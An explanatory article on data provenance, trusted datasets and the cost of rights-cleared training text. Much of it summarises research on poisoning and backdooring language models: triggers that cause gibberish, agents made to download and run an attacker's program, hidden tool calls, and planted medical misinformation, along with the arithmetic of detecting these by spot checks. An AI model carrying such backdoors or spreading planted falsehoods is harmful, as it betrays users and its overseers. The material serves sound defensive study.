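# The cost of trusted datasets for machine learning, and why data provenance is hard

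## What makes a dataset trusted, and what is data provenance?

A trusted dataset is one whose origin, integrity and content someone has checked against a stated standard, well enough to train a model on it or judge other data by it. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, on what terms, and what has been done to it since. Developers train most large models on data that no one has checked this way, much of it from the open web. Checking each item costs money, and some checks are impossible when the provenance record is missing.

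A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, every example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, gives the example of a model that recognises photographs of cats. Its training data might be pictures of cats, dogs, airplanes, coffee machines and cats sitting on coffee machines, and its testing data would be similar pictures that it has never trained on. The testing data are a reference set, a dataset that people use as the standard of correctness. Benchmarks, the public tests that researchers use to compare models, are also reference sets. An error in a reference set distorts the measurement because it can lower a model's score for a correct answer.

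Large language models are trained in stages that use different data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards body NIST, defines pretraining as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. This is usually done by self-supervised learning, in which the training program withholds part of a text and uses it as the label. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks with task-specific data. The taxonomy's example is InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its pretraining used plentiful, low-quality raw internet text, while the later stages used small, high-quality sets of ideal assistant responses, human comparisons between responses, and human prompts. Fine-tuning datasets, unlike pretraining text, are often small enough for people to read in full, but somebody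 has to pay the writers and then check their work.

### Origin, integrity, permission and validity

A buyer of data may want to check four things about an item, and the item can pass any one check and fail another.

- Origin: who made the item. A newspaper column by a named economist, exactly as she filed it, has a clear origin, and its figures may still be wrong.
- Integrity: whether the item has changed since a given moment. A snapshot is a copy of a changing source, taken at one time and then distributed. A snapshot of Wikipedia can reach a developer with every bit in place and still contain a vandal's edit that moderators later removed from the live page, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.
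- Permission: whether the buyer may use the item for the purpose in hand. A company can buy a full licence to ten thousand product reviews without learning that a click farm wrote them.
- Validity: whether the item is correct and harmless. A chapter of a current medical textbook on a pirate site may be right in every sentence, and the site had no right to post it.

Provenance is relevant to all four, but not equally. RAND's *Data Provenance* quotes IBM's definition of it as a historical record that captures metadata (data about the data, such as author, date and licence) as the data move through various processes. For language models, the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) includes everything that enters the model in training, fine-tuning or alignment. A good record directly shows where the data came from, but does not settle whether they are valid. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance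 that the US National Security Agency wrote with American and allied agencies, recommends content credentials, which are metadata cryptographically bound to a media file to show its origin and edits. It also warns that such metadata cannot by themselves establish whether the content is true.

The US intelligence community's definition of "integrity", which NSA reproduces, has a wide and a narrow sense. The wide sense is the degree to which data deserve trust because of their provenance and lineage. The narrow sense applies to data in transit and means that they have verifiably not changed unexpectedly. Only the narrow sense has a simple test. The publisher computes and posts a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The downloader computes the hash again, and a match shows that the two files are the same. A match does not show whether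 the file was already false or malicious when the publisher computed the hash.

Ordinary computer security has a similar limit. Sherman finds that existing practice, such as access controls and encryption, covers many risks to AI data but does not adequately stop tampering with training data, which calls for filtering. Securing stored data does not help if the data was already bad when it arrived from a regular source.

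Whether a developer may train on a work depends on both the work and how the developer obtained its copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets recent court decisions as treating whether training is a permitted use separately from whether the developer acquired the copy lawfully. A federal court in the Northern District of California held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Two developers could therefore train on the same text but have different legal positions because one bought the book and the other got it from a pirate library, and the text alone would not show which copy was pirated.

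Owners also signal their wishes in several places. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a large web-scraped collection of images and captions, and finds restrictions in image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks. The sets of restricted samples found by each search method overlapped very little, so a buyer who checks only one of these places will miss restrictions in the others. A stated licence may also be invalid, because someone may have redistributed the work under a licence that its rights holder never gave, a practice called licence laundering.

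How much each property matters depends on the use. For a reference set, validity matters most. A firm that sells its model will also care a good deal about permission. Many defences against deliberate tampering need a small trusted dataset, called a base set, as their sample of clean data. A single hidden bad item in a base set may matter more than a dozen honest mistakes.

### Poisoning and ordinary error

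Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Ordinary errors are made without that aim, such as when a tired worker labels a fox as a dog, or an upstream supplier switches a column from miles to kilometres without telling anyone. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's guide to supply-chain risks, lists low-quality and biased data with the note "not an intentional attack".

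Random errors largely cancel out because they point in all directions, and Carlini and colleagues describe modern neural networks as extremely resilient to them. A poisoner's errors all push in the same direction, so even a minute share of them can be enough to corrupt a model. Statistical bias also distorts results systematically, but it can be unintentional.

However, the data doesn't show whether an error was deliberate. The fox labeled "dog" looks the same whether the worker was tired or bribed. For systems already in use, NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in performance suggest that the world has drifted away from the training data, while abrupt changes suggest an attacker. That may help against crude attacks, but it does little against an attack that doesn't change performance on ordinary inputs.

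Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware through a popular virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from public input after release, which made them easy to poison.

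*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning attacks by what the attacker alters. In a label-only attack, the attacker changes the labels but not the content. For example, someone who can edit the labels of a spam filter's training set marks a hundred phishing emails "legitimate", and the filter learns to let such emails through.

In a content-only attack, or clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the content of examples but leaves their labels correct, so that they look legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that fits this pattern. The attackers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. These messages were correctly labeled as spam, but a filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail. Attackers often have to work this way because someone else assigns the labels. For example, someone who writes a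 malicious program can submit it to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures determine its label.

An attacker who controls both the training inputs and their labels can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a square of white pixels for an image model, or a word or phrase for a language model. In BadNets, a 2017 attack, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Testing the model on images without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor. Later researchers built clean-label backdoors, which don't require false labels but typically need more poisoned examples.

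The division between content and label fits labelled data best. In language model pretraining, the next word of the text is the label, so anyone who edits the text also edits the labels. The division applies again in fine-tuning, where the prompt is the content and the response is the label.

Human inspectors also find poisoned images harder to catch when the labels haven't been changed. Zeng and colleagues had people pick out clean images from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. People were good at noticing attacks that changed labels, though they still missed many of the poisoned images. When only the content had changed, their choices were close to random, because inspectors look for a mismatch between picture and label, and clean-label poisoning doesn't create one.

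### From a photograph to a training run

Suppose a birdwatcher photographs a heron and posts the picture on her website with the caption "grey heron, March" and a copyright notice at the foot of the page. She trusts visitors to respect the notice. Her domain registration is short-term, so she must keep renewing it.

A crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, reaches her page. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes the crawl that underlies much of the public training data for language models. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Common Crawl does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality.

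Next a dataset maintainer extracts the picture's address and caption from the page. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves, so many publish a URL-list dataset, which lists web addresses with captions or labels and leaves each user to download the content. Carlini and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, which consists of about five billion pairs of addresses and captions. Its images total several hundred terabytes. The maintainer trusts that the caption describes the picture and that the address will keep returning the same picture.

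The maintainer may upload the list to a dataset hub, a website for sharing datasets. The hub's operator relies on the uploader to describe the list's contents and licence. A developer finds the list there and downloads the pictures, often with a tool that a third party maintains. The developer is then trusting the hub, the tool's author and the current owner of every domain on the list. If the birdwatcher let her lease lapse and someone else now holds her domain, that person chooses which picture the developer gets, even though its caption in the list is still "grey heron".

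Web captions are often poor, so the developer may pay a labelling firm for better ones. The firm gives the work to crowd workers and mixes in gold questions, which have known answers, to check whether workers are paying attention. The developer trusts the firm, and the firm trusts that workers who pass the gold questions were as careful with the other items. The developer then filters and resizes the images and trains the model. Another company may later fine-tune the model for its own product. It trusts every earlier step, usually without having seen any of the training images.

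All these people, firms, websites and tools make up the data supply chain, which can fail even if none of them is dishonest. Carlini and colleagues assume that every maintainer, curator and toolmaker behaves honestly, and their attacks still work because each party relies on something that nobody has committed to keeping true. Information also gets lost along the chain. The list holds the address of each picture but may not hold the address of the page it appeared on, which is where the copyright notice was. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* therefore recommends that future releases include the web page each sample came from.

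Documents are often distributed as snapshots, which Wikipedia and Common Crawl publish regularly. Every client downloads the same copy from one curator, so clients don't depend on thousands of separate domain owners. However, they all receive whatever the pages contained when they were copied.

### Why nobody reads it all

Early deep-learning datasets held thousands of carefully chosen examples. At one second per image, one person can look through 50,000 images in about 14 hours. Five billion images would take about 1.4 million hours, or nearly 700 years of full-time work. Text would take even longer. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, would need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to be trained most efficiently. If a token is three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading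 them all once would take about 275,000 working years. Checking the text takes more than reading it, and checking a chemistry answer or a legal summary requires someone who knows the field.

Developers have to rely mostly on automatic filters instead, and *Tracing the Data Trail* calls filtering at this scale tedious by hand and treacherous to automate. NSA notes that web crawls, unlike other collections, have no trusted curator to notice a malicious edit and no original approved version whose hash a downloader could compare. It advises organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data until some infrastructure for trust exists. Most developers of large models have nonetheless accepted lower quality in return for quantity. That was a reasonable trade because their networks tolerate random errors, but this tolerance offers little protection against errors that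 someone has chosen deliberately.

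## How few bad examples do harm, and what can spot checks show?

Researchers have usually described the strength of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. In one 2024 pretraining study, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. By that measure large models look fairly safe, because no outsider could plausibly write 0.1% of their training text. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens for efficient training, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or nearly 200 million words.

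### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the most efficient amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

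The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Gibberish has very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, so the team counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

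The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team tested a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate versions, with examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success still tracked the number of poisoned examples used in training. However, the model needed more of them when the team packed many into the same batch, the group of examples processed before each update. The team suspects that success depends on the number of separate updates on poisoned data. A real attacker's documents would probably be too scattered for this to matter.

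Fine-tuning gave similar results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number also depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and ranged from 20 to 90 when the team changed it.

Even this much clean text doesn't stop the poison from working. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another plausible reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so little in it contradicts the poisoned documents.

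The result has limits. Anthropic's summary covers only "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", such as printing gibberish. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The study also did not show that the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In the team's small tests, further training on clean examples that answered German questions in English nearly removed the German backdoor from Pythia and cut its success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, those examples targeted the exact behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to target it.

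### Does the count hold for other backdoors?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour in an agent, a model whose output a computer executes as commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then put them through three further stages of clean training. They ran each finished agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any output contained the malicious command.

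On this task, 250 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 0% at all three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs, so the 20.8% could be luck, but the results don't support the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough to produce this behaviour. The attack became strong only when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, which is roughly 500,000 documents for the largest model. That model then ran the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was the rare string.

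Part of the gap between 250 and 500,000 documents comes from their length. Documents in the gibberish study averaged 1,680 tokens, while those of Hu and colleagues averaged only about 200, so 250 of the longer documents contain about as many tokens as 2,100 of the shorter ones. But runs with 2,500 of the shorter documents never got above 1.4% in the main test, so the harder behaviour does seem to need much more poison.

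Fine-tuning results better support the rule that harm depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, though the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes an agent call a hidden tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, the backdoor became common. Clean data did little to prevent the backdoor but helped hide it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

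An attack's success also depends on which examples are poisoned. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the model, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples were chosen. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A defender who tests a model's resistance by poisoning randomly chosen examples could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker can do by carefully choosing the same number.

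Model size alone predicts little about how susceptible a model is to bad training examples. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several behaviours in models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no clear pattern with size. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked nearly every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion, but it mostly failed on Llama-3.1-8B. That model was the most susceptible to a different backdoor, which stopped models from refusing harmful requests.

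The number of bad examples an attacker needs depends on the behaviour, the model, the training settings and the attacker's skill, so it will not always be 250. A defender can still sensibly plan around 250, because the attacker chooses the behaviour and may choose an easy one.

### Medical misinformation

A poisoner may also want a model to give false answers to everyone, without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study of such an attack in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health-research agency, they simulated the attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset.

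The dataset was the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, the New York University researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles, which replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field. Models trained on the altered versions produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical subjects that the team had not targeted.

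When the team then reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a model trained on clean data also gets some medical questions wrong. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a more useful comparison from the paper, which found that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

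Standard tests didn't detect the damage, because the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, calls this result unexpected. A benchmark can expose a false claim only if one of its questions covers that claim. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt didn't repair the models. The team had more success with a program that compared medical phrases in a model's output with a validated database of biomedical facts. It flagged a high percentage of the misinformation.

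The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. Both the corpus and the number of articles are 20 times as large as in the 2,000-article attack, so the estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a constant share of the corpus. That may be right for false facts, because a larger corpus contains more correct statements about vaccines that compete with the false ones, whereas almost nothing in clean text competes with a rare trigger. But at a quarter of a cent per article, even a constant share is cheap, and the attacker's harder problem is getting the articles into the training data.

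Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a milder kind of bias, a preference between rivals such as Boeing and Airbus or Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which poison made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to a favourable sentence about one company and to the same sentence with the names swapped. The poison clearly shifted the preference. Clean fine-tuning weakened the effect, especially in larger models. About 40% of it survived at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for agent backdoors, which survived better in larger models. Nobody yet knows whether post-training generally removes the effects of poisoned pretraining.

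### The arithmetic of a spot check

Benchmarks did not expose the backdoors either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. A developer might therefore look for the poison in the data instead, by reading a random sample of documents.

Suppose a dataset has N documents, k of them poisoned, and the developer reads a random sample of n. Each poisoned document has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample and a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. The sample misses all of them with probability of about

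(1 − n/N)^k

The formula is approximate because the draws are not quite independent. Each document already in the sample takes a place that another could have had. The resulting error is negligible when k is tiny compared with N.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of k poisoned documents in a dataset of N, the size n of a random sample must be about N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)). This is close to 3N/k unless k is very small. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, the sample must contain about 12 million documents.

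Suppose a reader needs one minute per document and earns $20 an hour, figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Reading twelve million documents would then take about 200,000 hours, or a hundred years of full-time work, and cost about $4 million. The table gives the result for other samples from the same dataset.

| Documents read | Hours | Cost | Chance of seeing at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
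| 10,000 | 167 | $3,300 | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 16,700 | $333,000 | 22% |
| 12 million | 200,000 | $4 million | 95% |
| 18.3 million | 305,000 | $6.1 million | 99% |
| 1 billion | 16.7 million | $333 million | 100% |

A small clean sample is weak evidence that the whole dataset is clean. If a developer reads 10,000 documents and finds none poisoned, she can conclude from the same formula, with 95% confidence, only that the dataset holds fewer than about 300,000 poisoned documents. That is 1,200 times the number needed for the gibberish backdoor.

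One minute may also be too little time to check a document. At 250 words a minute, a document of 1,680 tokens takes about five minutes to read. If every document in the dataset were that long, the 95% check would cost about $20 million, and reading all of them would cost about $1.7 billion.

A spot check that finds poisoned documents still leaves most of them in the dataset. A sample of 12 million documents will contain three of the 250 on average, leaving the other 247. The developer also won't know how many are left. If the sample contains exactly one, the best estimate is about 80 in the whole dataset, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 2 to 460. Finding one can help a great deal if all the poisoned documents share a strange trigger, because the developer can search for it. Hu and colleagues' documents would be much harder to trace. They looked like changelogs, forum answers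 and technical manuals, on thousands of topics, and in the more successful version the trigger was a file path that included the name of a well-known company. A search for that name would also return a great many harmless pages.

The only way to be sure of seeing every poisoned document is to read the whole dataset, which would cost $333 million. All the figures so far also assume that readers recognise every bad item they see. If they recognise only a fraction r, the chance of missing everything becomes (1 − rn/N)^k. With r at one half, the 95% check doubles to about 24 million documents and $8 million, and a complete reading would remove only about 125 of the 250. An attacker who expects this can plant 500 to keep 250 in place. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison to be useful, and the same applies to a human reader. One half may be too high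 an estimate. Anyone would notice a page of random tokens, but most people without medical training would miss a wrong drug dose in a fluent article, and the inspectors of clean-label images did little better than chance.

Good provenance records can make the search cheaper, because the sample size depends on the ratio of total to poisoned documents in the pool being sampled. Suppose the developer knows from her records that outsiders could have written only 10 million of the billion documents, and she can rule out tampering in the rest. If all 250 poisoned documents are among those 10 million, a sample of about 120,000 gives the same 95% chance of including at least one, for about $40,000. Without records, she can't tell which 10 million to sample from.

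In a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, roughly 50 poisoned ones were the fewest that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 50, a spot check would have to cover about 5,800 randomly chosen examples, at a cost of $1,900. Reading the whole set would cost about $33,000, which many firms could afford.

### Why ordinary errors are cheaper to measure

Sampling is much better suited to ordinary errors, because the developer wants to know how common they are. If 5% of documents contain errors, a random sample of 1,000 will give an estimate of about 5%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence. On the same assumptions, checking the sample takes 17 hours and costs $333. The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so the check costs the same for a million documents as for a billion.

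The rate is also what matters for general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that corrupted text raises a model's perplexity on clean text according to a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity and ε is the corrupted share of the pretraining tokens. The exponent a depends on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Estimating the corrupted share from a sample therefore gives a developer most of the information she needs about this kind of damage.

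She can learn almost nothing about a backdoor from the same sample. In a dataset of a billion documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.000025%, far too few to affect any estimate of the error rate. A sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including even one of them.

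## What does it cost to obtain text with clear rights?

Good records of who could have written a text make the search for poison cheaper, and a developer gets some of those records when she acquires text from people entitled to supply it. She can pay writers to produce new text, license existing text, or collect text that anyone may use free of charge. She pays mainly for permission, and estimates of the price range from under $1 billion to hundreds of billions of dollars per trillion words.

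### Paying people to write it

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have spent if they had hired people to write their training text from scratch. They assumed that a worker writes 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost per word is then

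$3.85 ÷ 1,800 ≈ $0.0021

and a trillion words cost about $2.1 billion. Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.5 trillion words, would have cost about $3.2 billion by this method.

Both assumptions are deliberately low. Thirty words a minute is a modest typing speed, but it leaves no time for thought, research or editing. At that pace Kandpal and Raffel could have written their own paper in about two hours, and they admit in a footnote that it took much longer. They also cite published rates of $1 to $50 an hour for data labelling. At $50 an hour, a trillion words would cost about $28 billion.

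Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with estimates of what each model had cost to train. The training estimates cover hardware and energy, and for a few models staff salaries too. For every model, the text would have cost more than the training. They give the range as 10 to 1,000 times the training cost, though DeepSeek-V3 is well outside it at about 6,000 times. GPT-4 is at about 300 times. They also looked at ten organisations that had recently trained large models. The text for one model would have cost eight of them more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and three of them more than the whole year's revenue.

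As a check, they applied their method to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and valued its 40 million words at $85,560. The publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much. That is 80 cents a word, or $800 billion for a trillion words. No developer needs that much encyclopaedia prose, but one who wants text written by experts and checked by editors should expect to pay closer to 80 cents a word than to the fifth of a cent their method implies.

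The calculation is a weaker guide to what developers should pay than the paper's title suggests. Replacement cost is what it would cost to make an equally useful dataset again, and people rarely pay that much for something that already exists and costs nothing to copy. A market price depends on what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. Someone who answered a question on a cookery forum in 2012 might let a developer use the answer for a few cents or for nothing, while a novelist who expects models to compete with her books might refuse any offer.

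The method also counts the full cost of the text for each model, although many developers train on the same web pages. If twenty developers shared the cost of a trillion words, each would pay about $107 million. A developer who paid by the word would also buy fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite a finding that a model can train on the same data four times with little loss of quality, which would cut the cost to a quarter. Their figure is therefore a fairly safe minimum for the cost of writing all the text again, but a licence for the existing text could cost much less.

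Kandpal and Raffel argue on moral grounds that developers should pay the people who wrote the training text. One objection is that training a model is much like learning from a blog post. A programmer who reads a post about the Rust language, speeds up her employer's software and gets a promotion owes the blogger nothing. The analogy is weaker when a developer copies millions of posts and sells a product that can replace the bloggers, which is part of Kandpal and Raffel's complaint. They give more weight to the objection that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models, and they suggest royalties as a way to spread the cost. Developers would then need to know whom to pay, and most web pages have no machine-readable record of their author.

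### Buying a licence

Whether a developer needs a licence depends on the country. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) describes the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organisations may copy any work they can lawfully access, and rights holders cannot opt out. Companies may also copy works for mining, but they must delete the copies when they no longer need them, and rights holders can opt out with a machine-readable notice. Some rights holders have used the opt-out to start selling mining licences.

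The prevailing view in Europe is that these exceptions cover training generative models. Stober and Dornis disagree, arguing that mining extracts knowledge from works, whereas developers train generative models to produce new works that resemble the old ones. If courts accept this argument, developers will need licences for far more European text. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

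Many owners have already made deals with AI developers. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements with publishers such as The Atlantic, Wiley and Vox Media, and with platforms such as Reddit, but give no prices. Even if a total were published, readers could not calculate the price per work without knowing how many works the contract covered.

A per-work figure is available from a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic in 2024 for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The parties agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before costs. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of them. The lawyers will receive $101.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's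 $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and the settlement's administrator expects expenses of about $15 million. If the rest went only to the claimed works, each would receive about $3,140, usually split between its author and publisher.

This payment is compensation for past copying, so it is a poor guide to the price of a licence. The owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying, but kept any claims over what its models had produced and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The amount reflects the damages a court could have awarded. US law sets an ordinary minimum of $750 per infringed work, a quarter of the settlement figure, and a maximum of $150,000. At the maximum, damages for the whole list would have been $72 billion. The list includes only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time, so many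 owners of the millions of books Anthropic downloaded will get nothing.

Developers can get books much more cheaply by buying and scanning print copies. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic also bought millions of print copies in bulk, removed the bindings and scanned the pages, and that the judge in the same lawsuit ruled this to be fair use. If buying and scanning a used copy costs $20, a developer could acquire 150 books for what the settlement pays for one. As long as that ruling stands, American publishers of printed books can't charge much more for a licence than a copy and a scan would cost, unless they offer something extra such as clean digital files. Other courts may rule differently, and the method doesn't work for text that was never printed, such as forum threads.

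The table compares these figures. It assumes that a book has 70,000 words, the length that Kandpal and Raffel use for a novel.

| Basis | Cost per word | Cost per trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| Print copies bought and scanned, at an assumed $20 each | $0.0003 | $290 million |
| New text at $3.85 an hour | $0.002 | $2.1 billion |
| New text at $50 an hour | $0.028 | $28 billion |
| Anthropic settlement, at $3,000 a book | $0.043 | $43 billion |
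| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 15th edition | $0.80 | $800 billion |

Finding the owners also costs money. The settlement's administrator gathered addresses from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, an ISBN database, Amazon and web searches, and sent notices to 594,945 possible claimants. Its expected expenses come to about $31 per listed work. The notices reached possible owners of 99.5% of the works, but by April, even with $3,000 on offer, nobody had claimed about 42,000 of them.

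Books are an easy case because they have identification numbers and usually a publisher. Kandpal and Raffel's method values a 2,000-word blog post at about $4. If finding and paying the blogger also cost $31, the administration would cost nearly eight times as much as the text. This gives developers a strong reason to deal with large publishers and platforms, which can license millions of items in one contract.

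A licence protects the developer from a lawsuit by the party that granted it, as long as she keeps to the agreed uses. It covers only the rights that party holds. A magazine's archive may include photographs and articles that the magazine had permission to print once but not to license to others. The developer also gets a known supplier, who can publish a hash of the delivered files and promise to report corrections. But a licence doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether the text is true. A newspaper's archive includes stories that the paper later corrected, and a forum's archive includes posts by anyone who opened an account.

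### Collecting text that is free to use

Kandpal and Raffel also helped to build a collection of text that is free to use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, wikis, computer code and transcribed videos. Some of it is in the public domain, which means that copyright has expired or never applied, as with works that US federal employees write in their jobs. The rest is openly licensed, which means that the rights holder lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The team accepted CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit to the author, and CC BY-SA, which also requires people who share adapted versions to use the same licence. It rejected Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or changes.

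The team's main difficulty was licence laundering, which leaves many copies with the wrong licence. The people responsible often mean no harm. For example, a fan types out the dialogue of a television episode and posts it on a wiki whose pages are all labelled CC BY-SA. A volunteer archives the wiki and copies that licence into the archive's description. A dataset builder who searches for CC BY-SA archives then collects the broadcaster's script along with the fans' own writing. Kandpal and colleagues downloaded about 330,000 wikis from such an archive and removed documents from wikis that appeared to contain a lot of laundered text, such as collections of song lyrics or transcripts.

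They tried to use only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information, so they left out OpenAlex (a catalogue of scholarly papers), YouTube Commons (a collection of video transcripts) and a set of posts from the discussion site Hacker News. They also left out text generated by models trained on unlicensed data, because the law has not settled whether anyone can freely license such text.

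A licence may also cover a collection without covering the documents in it. Popular web datasets such as Dolma and FineWeb have an open licence called ODC-By, which applies to the compilers' selection and arrangement. Each page's author still controls the copyright in that page. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) report the conclusions of 30 specialists convened in 2024 by the non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI. The paper says that many people wrongly believe Dolma's text is openly licensed. A developer who checks only the licence on a dataset's download page could easily make this mistake.

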